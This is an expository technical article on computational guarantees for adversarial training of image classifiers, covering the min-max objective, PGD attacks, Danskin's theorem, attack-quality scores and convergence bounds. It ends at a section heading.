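# Computational guarantees for adversarial training

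## What adversarial training solves and what a guarantee for it states

Adversarial training is a way to train a classifier so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change its answer. It is needed because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that look almost the same as ordinary ones but that the model gets wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of unseen digits correctly, but only 6.4% after a one-step attack that shifted each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, report results on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. An ordinary network scored 89.39% on clean test images and zero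 after a ten-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels.

### The objective and one training step

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small over n examples. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) measures how badly the model with weights θ predicts the label y from the input x. Adversarial training replaces each term of that average by its worst value over a set S of permitted changes, the perturbation set:

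minimise over θ:  Φ(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ max over δᵢ in S of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

Usually S is a ball of radius r. In the ℓ∞ norm, r limits the change to each pixel separately, and in the ℓ2 norm it limits the Euclidean length of the whole change. The attacker's task is the inner problem, maximising over δ, and the learner's is the outer problem, minimising over θ. Φ is the worst-case loss. The order matters because the attacker chooses δ after seeing the weights.

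Problems of this form have a long history in robust optimisation, going back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Mądry and colleagues made the form standard for neural networks, together with a recipe for attacking it, and Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, still describe adversarial training as the de facto approach to robustness. A single training step, much as Cevher, in *Optimization Challenges in Adversarial Machine Learning*, writes it out for students, runs like this:

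1. Draw a small random batch of training examples.
2. For each example, start from a random δ in S and repeat K times: δ ← Π(δ + α · sign(∇ℓ)). Here ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, α is a step size, and Π projects back to the nearest point of S. For an ℓ∞ ball, Π just clips every coordinate to the range from −r to r.
3. Keeping each δ fixed, compute the gradient of the loss with respect to θ at the altered inputs, average it over the batch, and move θ a short way against it.

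Step 2 is the projected gradient descent attack, or PGD, though Cevher notes that the name is a misnomer because the procedure performs gradient ascent. Replacing the K small steps with one full-sized step gives the fast gradient sign method, the attack behind the 6.4% figure. Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of size 0.01 for MNIST with r = 0.3, and 7 steps of size 2 for CIFAR-10 with r = 8 on the 255-level scale. Their CIFAR-10 training therefore takes eight gradient computations per example, compared with one in ordinary training. Danskin's theorem justifies keeping δ fixed in step 3, but it assumes an exact maximiser, which PGD may not have found.

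Theorists often study a simpler procedure, gradient descent-ascent (GDA), which keeps δ from one round to the next and takes one descent step in θ and one ascent step in δ per round. With equal step sizes, GDA can fail even on very easy problems, such as the loss θδ, whose solution is θ = δ = 0. A simultaneous step of size η multiplies θ² + δ² by 1 + η², so the iterates spiral outwards. The usual fix is to give θ a much smaller step than δ, so that δ can keep up with changes in θ. *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems* (Lin, Jin and Jordan, 2019) tests this two-timescale version on three image datasets, with a step of 0.00005 for the weights and 0.001 for the attack. It reached higher test accuracy in a given time than a method that made 20 attack steps per weight update. The loss included a penalty on large perturbations, which makes the attacker's problem easier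 when the penalty is strong enough.

### The vocabulary of the theorems

Every theorem about these algorithms assumes something about the shape of the loss and something about the information the algorithm receives.

- A function is *G-Lipschitz* if its value changes by at most G times the distance moved. The function |x| is 1-Lipschitz.
- A function is *L-smooth* if its gradient is L-Lipschitz. The function x² is 2-smooth, while |x| has a kink at zero and is not smooth for any L.
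- A function is *convex* if the straight segment between two points of its graph never dips below the graph, as with x². It is *concave* if its negative is convex, as with −x².
- A function is *μ-strongly concave*, for some μ > 0, if it stays concave after the addition of (μ/2)‖x‖². The function −x² qualifies with μ = 2. A straight line is concave but not strongly so.
- The *condition number* κ is L/μ. For −(100a² + b²)/2 it is 100: an ascent step short enough to be safe in the steep direction a covers only 1% of the remaining distance in the flat direction b.
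- An *exact gradient oracle* returns the true gradient at any point the algorithm asks about, as backpropagation over the whole training set does. A *noisy* one returns an estimate that is right on average and has variance at most σ², as backpropagation over a random batch does.
- *Oracle complexity* is the number of such queries an algorithm needs on the hardest function in a class. To maximise a linear function over a ball, one query is enough, since the gradient is the same everywhere and points at the answer.

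Min-max problems are described by a pair of adjectives, the first for how the loss depends on θ and the second for how it depends on δ. "Nonconvex-strongly-concave" means that the loss need not be convex in the learner's variable θ but is strongly concave in the attacker's variable δ, so the attacker's problem has a single maximum. The smoothness constant L covers both variables jointly. Neural networks generally fall outside this class because their loss, besides being nonconvex in the weights, is not concave in the input. Networks built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and the input itself otherwise, are not smooth either.

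### Four things a theorem can establish

A proof about adversarial training may guarantee a good attack, a stationary point of Φ, a global minimum of Φ, or low robust error on new data. Papers sometimes call any of these "convergence" or "robustness", but none of them alone guarantees the other three.

*A good attack* means a good choice of δ for fixed weights. Wang and colleagues score an attack by the largest first-order increase in the loss that moving δ within the ball could still produce. The score is r‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩, where g is the gradient at the attacked input. It is zero when the gradient vanishes, or when every pixel is already at its limit in the direction that increases the loss. In their CIFAR-10 tests, attacks with lower scores did more damage. But a score of zero does not rule out a stronger attack elsewhere in the ball unless the loss is concave in δ, and even a local minimum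 of the loss inside the ball scores zero. A good attack also does not show that the weights are good, since an attack can be perfect even on an untrained network.

*A stationary point of Φ* is a statement about θ. Where Φ is differentiable, θ is ε-stationary if ‖∇Φ(θ)‖ ≤ ε, so that no small change of the weights lowers the worst-case loss at a rate above ε. The trouble is that Φ can have kinks, typically at weights where two different attacks tie for the worst, and there the definition is too strict to be useful. If Φ(θ) = |θ|, a point one millionth away from the minimum still has slope 1 and fails. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2024), in *Two-Timescale Gradient Descent Ascent Algorithms for Nonconvex Minimax Optimization*, therefore use the gradient of a smoothed copy of Φ, the Moreau envelope:

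Φ_λ(θ) = min over w of [ Φ(w) + ‖w − θ‖² / (2λ) ]

The envelope of |θ| has slope θ/λ near zero, so every θ within λε of the minimum passes the test that the envelope's slope be at most ε in size. More generally, if the loss is L-smooth and concave in δ, and λ = 1/(2L), any point that passes lies within ε/(2L) of a point where Φ itself has a slope of at most ε.

A small gradient is not evidence of a small loss. The weights may be at a poor local minimum, a saddle point, or in principle a maximum. The algorithm's current perturbation may also be a poor one. Lin and colleagues point out that their proof allows large changes in δ after θ has almost stopped changing.

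Finding *a global minimum of the training objective* would settle the optimisation question. Lin and colleagues note that this is NP-hard in general, so a polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist, and theorems that guarantee a global minimum need a special model or special data. Even a global minimum can be useless. Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD and got classifiers that gave every input the same label, although ordinary training had made the same networks accurate. They attribute this to limited capacity, since a small network may have no weights that make the worst-case loss low.

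A low minimum value guarantees that few training examples can be attacked successfully. With the usual cross-entropy loss, a value below ln 2 (about 0.69) on an attacked example means that the model assigns the correct label a probability above one half. Therefore, at most a fraction Φ(θ)/ln 2 of the training examples have a permitted perturbation that fools the model. This bound requires the true Φ, with the inner problem solved exactly, and applies only to the training examples.

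A user wants *low robust error on new data*. Robust error is the probability that some perturbation in S makes the classifier wrong on a fresh example from the same source as the training data. Bounding it requires relating an average over n examples to an expectation, and Cevher's slides connect the two only with an "≈" sign. Such a bound may assume an exact minimiser of Φ without showing that any fast algorithm reaches one. It also doesn't cover perturbations outside S. The MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained at r = 0.3 lost accuracy sharply soon after the perturbations exceeded that size.

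Accuracy against a particular attack is an upper bound on robust accuracy. The same MNIST network scored 93.2% against PGD with 40 steps and 89.3% against PGD with 100 steps and 20 random restarts, so its true robust accuracy on those test images is at most 89.3%.

### The example (δθ)²

Many theorems guarantee only a *first-order Nash pair*, which resembles a stationary point of Φ but is weaker. It is a pair (θ, δ) at which neither player can improve to first order by moving alone. *Solving a Class of Non-Convex Min-Max Games Using Iterative First Order Methods* (2019) adopts such pairs as a deliberately less ambitious goal. *STON'R Converges to First-Order Nash Equilibria of Multiplayer Games* (2026) notes that other papers call them game-stationary points or variational equilibria. A first-order Nash pair always exists when the loss is continuously differentiable and both players choose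 from closed, bounded, convex sets, but finding one is believed to be intractable in general.

Let the weight θ and the perturbation δ be single numbers, let the loss be (δθ)², and let |δ| ≤ r. The two partial derivatives are

∂/∂θ = 2δ²θ  and  ∂/∂δ = 2δθ².

At δ = 0 both gradients vanish for every θ, so every pair (θ, 0) is an exact first-order Nash pair. The attacker does best at δ = r or δ = −r, so the worst-case loss is Φ(θ) = r²θ², and its only minimum is at θ = 0. With r = 1, the loss and both gradients are 0 at (5, 0), so GDA started there would never move, even though the worst-case loss is 25 and Φ has slope 10.

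The problem is on the attacker's side. The loss curves upwards in δ, so δ = 0 is the attacker's worst choice, but the first derivative is zero there, just as it would be at an interior maximum. A random start is enough to avoid this here, because PGD with sign steps moves from any nonzero δ to the boundary, where the learner gets the correct slope, 2r²θ. If the loss were concave in δ, the problem would not arise, because any point with zero slope would be a maximum. Lin and colleagues show that if the loss is μ-strongly concave in δ, a pair that is stationary to within ε/(2κ) gives weights that are 2ε-stationary for Φ. If the loss is only concave, the pair has to meet a much tighter tolerance, of order ε².

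A global solution can also fail to be a first-order Nash pair. *Non-convex Min-Max Optimization* (2020) considers the function 0.2xy − cos y, with the minimiser choosing x between −1 and 1 and the maximiser choosing y between −2π and 2π. The global solutions are (0, π) and (0, −π), and neither is a first-order Nash pair. At (0, π) the slope in x is 0.2π, so a minimiser who took y as fixed would lower x. The maximiser would then switch to a y near −π, making the worst case worse than at x = 0.

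Of the two notions, stationarity of Φ is fairly clearly the better fit for adversarial training. The attacker moves second and can respond, and *Nonsmooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization* (2022) suggests that stationarity of Φ may be more attractive for such sequential games. Lin and colleagues make the more practical point that people who train classifiers want the robust classifier and have little use for the adversarial noise.

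### How to read a rate such as ε⁻²

The exponent comes from how much each gradient step lowers Φ. Suppose Φ is smooth with constant M and an algorithm can follow its exact gradient. A step of size 1/M lowers Φ by at least ‖∇Φ‖²/(2M). If every gradient along the way is larger than ε, then T steps lower Φ by more than Tε²/(2M), but they cannot lower it by more than Δ, the gap between the starting value and the minimum. So some iterate must be ε-stationary within 2MΔ/ε² steps, and halving ε quadruples this bound. The argument shows only that some iterate is ε-stationary, not necessarily the last one, which explains why guarantees commonly include this proviso. The method that Lin and colleagues analyse returns an iterate picked at random.

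A theorem may count weight updates, or it may count gradient evaluations, including those spent on attacks. If each update contains a long attack, the two counts differ by a factor of about the number of attack steps. An exact gradient of Φ requires a pass over the whole training set with every example attacked to the optimum. Conventions for ε also differ. Cevher's table of rates bounds the *squared* gradient norm after k steps, by order 1/k with exact gradients and 1/√k with noisy ones. Bringing the gradient norm itself down to ε therefore takes order ε⁻² or ε⁻⁴ steps, which at ε = 0.01 is ten thousand or a hundred million before any constants. The exponent alone does not show what kind of point the algorithm finds. *Obtaining Game-Stationary Points for Smooth Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Problems via First-Order Methods* (2026) reaches ε⁻², up to logarithms, without any concavity, but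 its target is the first-order Nash pair, whose conditions allow the maximising player to be at a local minimum, as the attacker is at (5, 0).

The rate treats everything other than ε as fixed. For two-timescale GDA with exact gradients in the nonconvex-strongly-concave case, the full bound of Lin and colleagues is of order

(κ²LΔ + κL²D²) / ε²,

where D is the diameter of the perturbation set. Set L, Δ and D to 1 and ε to 0.01. With κ = 10 this comes to about a million evaluations, and with κ = 100 to about a hundred million. For comparison, *Complexity Lower Bounds for Nonconvex-Strongly-Concave Min-Max Optimization* (2021) proves that no deterministic first-order method can do better than order √κ · ε⁻². Both results read "ε⁻²" in an abstract that leaves out κ, yet at κ = 100 they are a factor of a thousand apart. The dimension d can hide in the same way. An ℓ∞ ball of radius r has Euclidean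 diameter 2r√d, so for a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 numbers and r of about 0.03, D is roughly 3.5.

Constants of this kind describe the worst function in a class. A real training run may converge much faster, since L is a global bound and the loss can be flatter along the algorithm's path. Cevher's slide reads "Rates are not everything!" and names total computational effort as what matters. Training can also be slower than the rate suggests. Feng and Paudice prove that for adversarially trained logistic regression, a linear classifier, the loss falls roughly as 1/t after t steps when some classifier withstands every permitted attack on the training data, but the hidden constant depends on the dataset. They also prove that for any attack radius and any number of steps chosen in advance, there is a dataset on which the loss after that many steps is still above its minimum by an amount that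 depends only on the radius.

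## Proofs about inexact attacks and the gradient of the worst-case loss

A training step computes the gradient in θ with the perturbation held constant, even though the worst perturbation depends on θ. Danskin's theorem, from J. M. Danskin's work in the 1960s on max-min problems in weapons allocation, gives conditions under which this dependence adds no term to the derivative of the worst-case loss Φ. PGD often breaks those conditions because it may return one of several perturbations that tie for the worst, or stop before finding any of them.

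### Danskin's theorem

Take a single training example and write f(θ, δ) for its loss, so that Φ(θ) is the maximum of f(θ, δ) over the perturbation set S. Let S*(θ) be the set of perturbations that attain the maximum. The theorem, as *Interpreting Robust Optimization via Adversarial Influence Functions* (2020) and Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, state it, needs the following:

- S is compact, which for a set of vectors means closed and bounded.
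- f is continuous, and for every δ in S it is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇θf(θ, δ) is continuous in θ and δ together.

Then Φ has a slope in every direction v, and the slope is

Φ′(θ; v) = max over δ in S*(θ) of ⟨v, ∇θf(θ, δ)⟩.

If S*(θ) has only one member δ*, then Φ is differentiable at θ and ∇Φ(θ) = ∇θf(θ, δ*). Adversarial training uses this formula. The theorem doesn't require f to be concave in δ or convex in θ.

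The proof bounds the rate at which Φ rises from below and above. For the lower bound, Φ(θ + tv) is at least f(θ + tv, δ*) for any δ* in S*(θ), and this equals Φ(θ) + t⟨v, ∇θf(θ, δ*)⟩ up to terms that shrink faster than t. So Φ rises at least as fast as the loss at any of the worst perturbations. For the upper bound, let δₜ be a worst perturbation at θ + tv. Since f(θ, δₜ) is at most Φ(θ), the rise in Φ is at most f(θ + tv, δₜ) − f(θ, δₜ). By compactness, δₜ approaches S*(θ) as t shrinks, so Φ cannot rise faster than the fastest-rising loss among the perturbations in S*(θ).

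A unique worst perturbation is sufficient for the worst-case loss to have a gradient, but not necessary. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, states the weaker requirement that all the worst perturbations give the same gradient in θ. For example, with the loss (δθ)², the perturbations δ = r and δ = −r are equally bad, but both give the gradient 2r²θ.

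Cevher notes that networks with ReLU units or max-pooling violate the differentiability condition. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) therefore uses a version of the result for functions that are only locally Lipschitz. This version replaces the gradient of Φ with a set called the subdifferential, which is built from the convex hull of the gradients at all optimal attacks. (The convex hull of some vectors is the set of their weighted averages with nonnegative weights.) One optimal attack is enough to obtain a member of the subdifferential, but a merely stationary attack is not. The paper gives an example where a stationary attack produces a zero update and training stops.

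### When several perturbations are equally bad

Mądry and colleagues drew a stronger conclusion from the theorem. In Corollary A.2, they claim that if δ̄ is any maximiser and g = ∇θf(θ, δ̄) is not zero, then −g is a descent direction for Φ, meaning that a short enough step along −g lowers the worst-case loss. This is true when the maximiser is unique but can fail when there are several. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the step raises the loss at every learning rate.

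Danskin's formula shows that Φ rises in the direction +g at a rate of at least ‖g‖², because g is one of the candidates in the maximum. If Φ were differentiable, it would therefore fall in the direction −g. But the slope in the theorem is one-sided, and at a kink a function can rise in both directions. Cevher's lecture uses the example f = xδ with δ between −1 and 1, for which Φ(x) = |x|. At x = 0 every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives g = 1, and stepping from 0 to −t raises Φ from 0 to t.

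One could object that x = 0 is already the minimum of |x|, so there is nothing to descend to. An example with two weights answers this. Let

f(θ, δ) = δ(g₁·θ) + (1 − δ)(g₂·θ),  with g₁ = (1, 0), g₂ = (−2, 1) and δ in [0, 1].

The worst-case loss is Φ(θ) = max(θ₁, −2θ₁ + θ₂). At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ in [0, 1], so every such δ is an optimal attack. If the attack returns δ = 1, whose gradient is g₁, a step of length t along −g₁ leads to (−t, 0). There the first term is −t and the second is 2t, so Φ rises to 2t for every t > 0. If the attack instead returns δ = 0, whose gradient is g₂, a step along −g₂ leads to (2t, −t), and Φ again rises to 2t.

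A descent direction still exists. The weighted average 0.7g₁ + 0.3g₂ equals (0.1, 0.3), the shortest vector in the convex hull of g₁ and g₂. Moving to −t(0.1, 0.3) changes the first term to −0.1t and the second to 0.2t − 0.3t = −0.1t, so Φ falls to −0.1t. The attack δ = 0.7 alone would have given this gradient, but the attacker's problem provides no reason to choose it over the other attacks, which are equally optimal. Only attacks with δ between 2/3 and 5/7, about 5% of the interval, give a descent direction.

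Φ is locally Lipschitz, so it is differentiable at almost every θ, and exact ties between attacks with different gradients are rare in that sense. But training takes steps of finite length, and a nearby kink does similar harm. At θ = (0.001, 0) in the example, the worst attack is unique and its gradient is g₁. Very short steps along −g₁ lower Φ, but any step longer than 0.0015 raises it.

Minimisation can also move the weights towards points where two worst-case attacks tie. With squared error and a linear model, an ℓ2 attacker shifts the prediction up or down by r‖θ‖, whichever increases the error more. If the model fits the example perfectly, both shifts increase the error equally, but their gradients differ. Sabelli's analysis of such models stops when Danskin's theorem first ceases to apply, and it excludes θ = 0 as a starting point for the same reason.

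There is some evidence of multiple solutions in networks. Cevher's seminar slides for *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* show PGD runs from different random starts on the same image. The perturbations stay well apart in Euclidean distance, while their losses cluster around a value far above the clean loss. This suggests a tie but doesn't establish one, because nobody knows whether any of these perturbations is a global maximiser, and similar losses need not be equal.

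### Descending on several attacks at once

Latorre and colleagues propose an algorithm called Danskin's Descent Direction, or DDi, which computes several attacks per input instead of one. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) denotes the number of attacks by M. DDi takes the gradient with respect to θ at each attack, finds the best convex combination of these gradients, and steps in the opposite direction. In the example above, the attacks δ = 0 and δ = 1 would be enough to recover (0.1, 0.3).

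The shortest combination works because, if ḡ is the shortest vector in the hull, every other g in the hull satisfies ⟨ḡ, g⟩ ≥ ‖ḡ‖². So a step along −ḡ lowers all the tied losses, each at a rate of at least ‖ḡ‖², and no other direction of the same length has a higher minimum rate. If ḡ is zero, no direction lowers Φ to first order, as with |x| at zero. The guarantee depends on the M attacks representing all of S*(θ), which can be infinite, and running M attacks takes M times as much compute as running one.

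DDi reduced the robust loss in a synthetic problem where PGD's directions did not. On CIFAR-10, Latorre and colleagues report that robustness rose faster early in training with DDi than with PGD, and that training was more stable. Those networks had smooth activations and no batch normalisation, a common operation that rescales activations using statistics of the current batch. With ReLU units and batch normalisation, PGD still performed better, and Latorre and colleagues write that current theory cannot explain why. Cevher remarks in his own lecture that in practice "the lack of descent does not seem to matter."

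A partial explanation is that a step can be useful without lowering Φ. Suppose first that f is convex in θ, as it is in the example. Then for the gradient g at any optimal attack and any other weights w,

Φ(w) ≥ f(w, δ*) ≥ Φ(θ) + ⟨g, w − θ⟩.

If Φ(w) is lower than Φ(θ), the inner product must be negative, so a short enough step along −g brings θ closer to w. In the example, the step from (0, 0) to (−1, 0) raises Φ from 0 to 2 but shortens the distance to (−1, −3), where Φ = −1, from 3.16 to 3. Continuing with single attacks and steps of size 1 gives the values 2, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, −1, so Φ first falls below its starting value at the tenth step. A step of the same size along −(0.1, 0.3) lowers Φ immediately, but only by 0.1.

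For losses that are nonconvex but L-smooth in θ, the inequality holds after subtracting (L/2)‖w − θ‖² from the right-hand side, so the argument still works near the current weights. It doesn't cover ReLU networks, where PGD's advantage over DDi remains unexplained. Corollary A.2 is false, so it can't be used to prove that each step of adversarial training makes progress, but this doesn't show that adversarial training fails.

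### Scoring an attack that stops early

Even when read correctly, Danskin's theorem assumes an optimal attack. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) acknowledges that the theorem "does not strictly apply" because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly, and appeals to good results in practice. For attacks that find only a local maximum, Mądry and colleagues argued that one can shrink S to a smaller set S′ on which the attack is optimal and apply the theorem there. A short enough step then lowers the loss at the adversarial example the attack found. However, S′ can change after every update, and lowering the loss on S′ does not limit the loss elsewhere in S.

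To say more, one needs a measure of how far an attack is from optimal. The gradient norm is unsuitable, since the best attack often lies on the boundary of the ball, where the gradient need not vanish. The score of Wang and colleagues, which they call the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC, adapts the Frank-Wolfe gap, a standard measure in constrained optimisation. With g = ∇δf(θ, δ), its definition for any perturbation set S is

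c(δ) = max over δ′ in S of ⟨δ′ − δ, g⟩.

It is never negative, because δ′ = δ is allowed. To obtain the closed form for the ℓ∞ ball, split the inner product into ⟨δ′, g⟩ and −⟨δ, g⟩. Only the first part depends on δ′, and since the constraint limits each coordinate separately, the maximisation separates too. The best choice in coordinate j is δ′ⱼ = r·sign(gⱼ), which contributes r|gⱼ|. Summing gives

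c(δ) = r‖g‖₁ − ⟨δ, g⟩ = Σⱼ (r|gⱼ| − δⱼgⱼ).

Pixel j adds nothing to the score if it is at the correct end of its range, and 2r|gⱼ| if it is at the wrong end. For instance, with g = (3, −1) and δ = (r, r), the first pixel is at the correct end and the second is at the wrong end, so the score is 2r.

If f is concave in δ, the loss at the best attack exceeds the loss at δ by at most the score c(δ). The attacker can compute this certificate without knowing the best attack. However, a small score does not guarantee an accurate gradient in θ, which the learner needs. In the two-weight example at θ = (0.001, 0), the loss is 0.003δ − 0.002. The best attack is δ = 1, but δ = 0 has a score of only 0.003. With δ = 0, the learner would use (−2, 1) instead of the true gradient (1, 0), an error of length 3.16.

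The score also depends on the scale of the loss. It is at most 2r‖g‖₁, so every perturbation scores low when the model is so confident that its loss has almost no slope. In that case, a low score is weak evidence of a strong attack. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* documents a related failure in text classifiers. Some forms of adversarial training produced highly miscalibrated models that disrupted the attacks' search, making robustness appear up to three times as high as it was. Adjusting the scale of the model's outputs before attacking (temperature scaling) revealed the overestimate.

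### A convergence theorem with an error floor

Wang and colleagues turn the score into a guarantee for the weights. Suppose every attack during training reaches a score of at most τ. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

- *Smoothness.* The gradient in θ changes by at most L_θθ times a change in θ and at most L_θδ times a change in δ. The gradient in δ changes by at most L_δθ times a change in θ.
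- *Local strong concavity.* The loss is μ-strongly concave in δ throughout the perturbation set of every training example.
- *Bounded noise.* The gradient of Φ on a random batch, with exact attacks, has variance at most σ².

Strong concavity does most of the work. It makes the worst attack δ* unique, so ties disappear and Danskin's formula applies. It also limits how fast δ* can move as the weights change, which makes Φ smooth with constant M = L_θθ + L_θδL_δθ/μ. Finally, it turns a low score into a short distance. If δ̂ is the attack that PGD found, strong concavity gives

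μ‖δ̂ − δ*‖² ≤ ⟨∇δf(θ, δ̂) − ∇δf(θ, δ*), δ* − δ̂⟩ ≤ τ.

In the second inequality, the term with the gradient at δ̂ is at most the score, and the term with the gradient at δ* cannot be positive because δ* is optimal. So δ̂ is within √(τ/μ) of δ*, and the learner's gradient has an error of at most L_θδ√(τ/μ).

What remains is the usual descent argument for a smooth function, with an error added to each gradient. Let Δ be the gap between the initial Φ and its minimum. After T updates with step size √(Δ/(TMσ²)), and T at least ΔM/σ²,

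average over t of E‖∇Φ(θₜ)‖² ≤ 4σ√(MΔ/T) + 2L_θδ²τ/μ.

The first term shrinks with more updates, and reducing it to ε² takes on the order of ε⁻⁴ updates, as is usual with noisy gradients. With σ, M and Δ all equal to 1, reducing it to 0.0001, which corresponds to a gradient norm of 0.01, takes 1.6 billion updates. The second term does not depend on T. With L_θδ = 1, μ = 0.1 and τ = 0.001 it is 0.02, so the theorem cannot guarantee a gradient norm below about 0.14 however long training runs. Lowering that limit to 0.01 requires τ = 0.000005. The limit comes from an upper bound, and Wang and colleagues don't prove that training stalls there.

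The paper applies the theorem to a training method that starts with weak attacks and strengthens them. PGD stops on an image once the image's score falls below a target. On CIFAR-10 the target began at 0.5 and fell linearly to zero by epoch 100 of 120. On a large network, the method had 48.7% accuracy under a 20-step attack, compared with 45.8% for the standard recipe, but its clean accuracy was lower, at 85.0% compared with 87.3%. The theorem does not explain the gain. Its proof still works with τ replaced by the average tolerance over the run, so by the same argument weak attacks early on can only worsen the bound. The algorithm also limits PGD to ten steps, even if the score has not reached the target. A reader, Jiaojiao Fan, found a bug in the original proof, and the bound given here is the corrected one.

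The strong-concavity assumption is hard to defend for networks. If all the weights are zero, the output doesn't depend on the input, so the loss is constant in δ. A ReLU network is linear on each of many small regions of input space, and cross-entropy is convex in the network's outputs. The loss is therefore convex in δ on each region, so no ReLU network trained with cross-entropy satisfies the assumption, whatever its weights. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker's problem becomes more concave as the ball shrinks. For these networks, a smaller ball makes the loss closer to linear, which makes attacks easier but doesn't give a positive μ. To justify the assumption, the paper cites work on distributional robustness, where a penalty on the size of the perturbation can create strong concavity, but the hard limit r has no such penalty.

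Analyzing the attack on an actual network would avoid the assumption. *Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, 2020) is an early attempt to analyze the convergence of gradient-based attackers. It found that early in training, a smaller input scale leads to faster convergence and a more regular loss.

### Attacks that reuse gradients

A ten-step PGD attack needs ten forward and backward passes through the network. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues proposed You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), an attack that needs less computation because the perturbation δ enters the network only at the first layer. By the chain rule, the gradient of the loss in δ is J(δ)ᵀp, where J(δ) is the derivative of the first layer and p is the gradient of the loss with respect to that layer's output. Computing p requires a pass through all the layers, while computing J takes little work. YOPO-m-n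 computes p only m times and takes n attack steps with each value. With m = 5 and n = 3, the attack takes 15 steps with about as much computation as five PGD steps.

*Robust Deep Learning as Optimal Control* (Seidman, Fazlyab and colleagues, 2020) gave the first convergence proof for this method. The paper treats each layer of a network as a moment in time, the activations as the state of a system, and the weights as the controls that steer it. The attacker disturbs the initial state. Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that optimal controls must satisfy, gives each layer a separate optimisation problem, and p links the first layer to the rest. The perturbation appears only in the first layer's problem, so the attacker can work on that problem alone while p stays fixed.

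The proof treats both players as gradient methods with inexact oracles, meaning that each receives a gradient with a bounded error:

1. While p is frozen, δ takes up to n − 1 steps of size α away from the point where p was correct. Because the layers are Lipschitz, the error in p is at most a constant C′ times α(n − 1).
2. Known results on inexact oracles then apply to the attacker. On a strongly concave problem, gradient ascent with slightly wrong gradients approaches the maximum at a geometric rate until it reaches an error set by the size of the mistakes.
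3. The attack that comes out is slightly wrong, so the learner's gradient is too, and the argument continues as in Wang and colleagues' theorem.

The resulting bound has the same first term, 4σ√(MΔ/N) after N updates, plus a multiple of

E(m, n) = a(1 − μ/L)^(mn+1) + b(n − 1)²,

where L is the smoothness constant of the loss in δ, and a and b do not depend on m or n. The first part is what remains because the attack takes only finitely many steps. The second comes from the frozen gradients and vanishes at n = 1, which is ordinary gradient ascent. Raising m always helps, so m should be as large as the computing budget allows. Raising n helps only up to a point, after which the quadratic term outweighs the exponential one. Seidman and colleagues tested this on MNIST with m = 5 and m = 10, training for ten epochs, and robust accuracy did drop quickly once n passed a certain value.

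The agreement is only qualitative, because the constants are far too large to predict the best n. If each of T layers has Lipschitz constant K, the paper's C′ grows roughly like K^(3T). For K = 2 and T = 10, C′ is about 70 billion, and b contains the square of C′. The smoothness assumptions exclude ReLU units but allow sigmoid, tanh and ELU activations. As before, the proof needs strong concavity.

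Two steps of the proof need repair. First, one lemma bounds the learner's gradient error by a multiple of a mean squared gradient, but its proof supports only a multiple of the square root of that quantity. Correcting this changes the factor in front of E(m, n) from 1/μ to 1/μ². Second, the proof measures the quality of an attack by the gradient in δ, and its bound on that gradient tends to zero for n = 1 and large m. As stated, this bound holds only if the maximum lies inside the ball. For the loss −(δ − 2)²/2 with |δ| ≤ 1, for example, the best attack is δ = 1, where the gradient is 1. This seems straightforward to fix, because for a strongly concave loss the shortfall of an attack directly bounds its distance from the best one, even at the boundary. Neither correction changes the roles of m and n.

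### Single-step attacks and recent results

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step from δ = 0, moving each pixel by r in the direction given by the sign of its initial gradient. A pixel contributes to the FOSC score only if its gradient gⱼ after the step has the opposite sign, and its contribution is then 2r|gⱼ|. If the loss is linear across the ball, no gradient changes sign and the single step is optimal.

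When the loss is curved in δ, the theory gives almost no useful guarantee. If the gradient in δ is L-Lipschitz, the score after one step is at most 2Ldr², where d is the number of input coordinates. For CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255 this is about 6L. Wang and colleagues' argument then bounds the learner's squared gradient error by 2κL_θδ²dr², with κ = L/μ. But two points of the ball are at most 2r√d apart, so the squared error is at most 4L_θδ²dr² even without an attack, and this bound is tighter whenever κ exceeds 2.

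Training with single-step attacks can lead to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model loses its robustness within a single epoch. Wong and colleagues had suggested adding a random step before the attack, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion show in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that this does not prevent the collapse. Training uses the loss only at the points the attack reaches, so it can lower that loss by curving the loss surface until one step no longer finds the bad perturbations, while Φ stays high.

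The weight updates present further obstacles. *AT-Field* (2026) proves that training examples in different batches can act as players in a game without a potential, meaning that no single function decreases whenever one player improves. Gradient descent can then cycle, and the training loss may never settle. This result is compatible with the theorem of Wang and colleagues because that theorem assumes that the batch gradients average to the gradient of one smooth function and uses a step size that shrinks as the planned number of updates grows.

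Sabelli assumes that the learner sees a fresh Gaussian example at every step and that the attacker solves the inner problem exactly, so there is no attack error. For least squares under ℓ2 attacks, Sabelli shows that no constant learning rate guarantees that stochastic gradient descent moves steadily towards a minimiser of the adversarial risk, whereas some constant rates do for ordinary least squares without label noise. One reason is that ordinary noiseless regression has a solution at which the gradient of every example is zero, so the updates shrink to zero as the weights approach it. An attacker who can always shift the prediction by r‖θ‖ leaves an error on every example, so the updates keep moving the weights even at the minimum.

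## Convergence rates when the attack problem is concave

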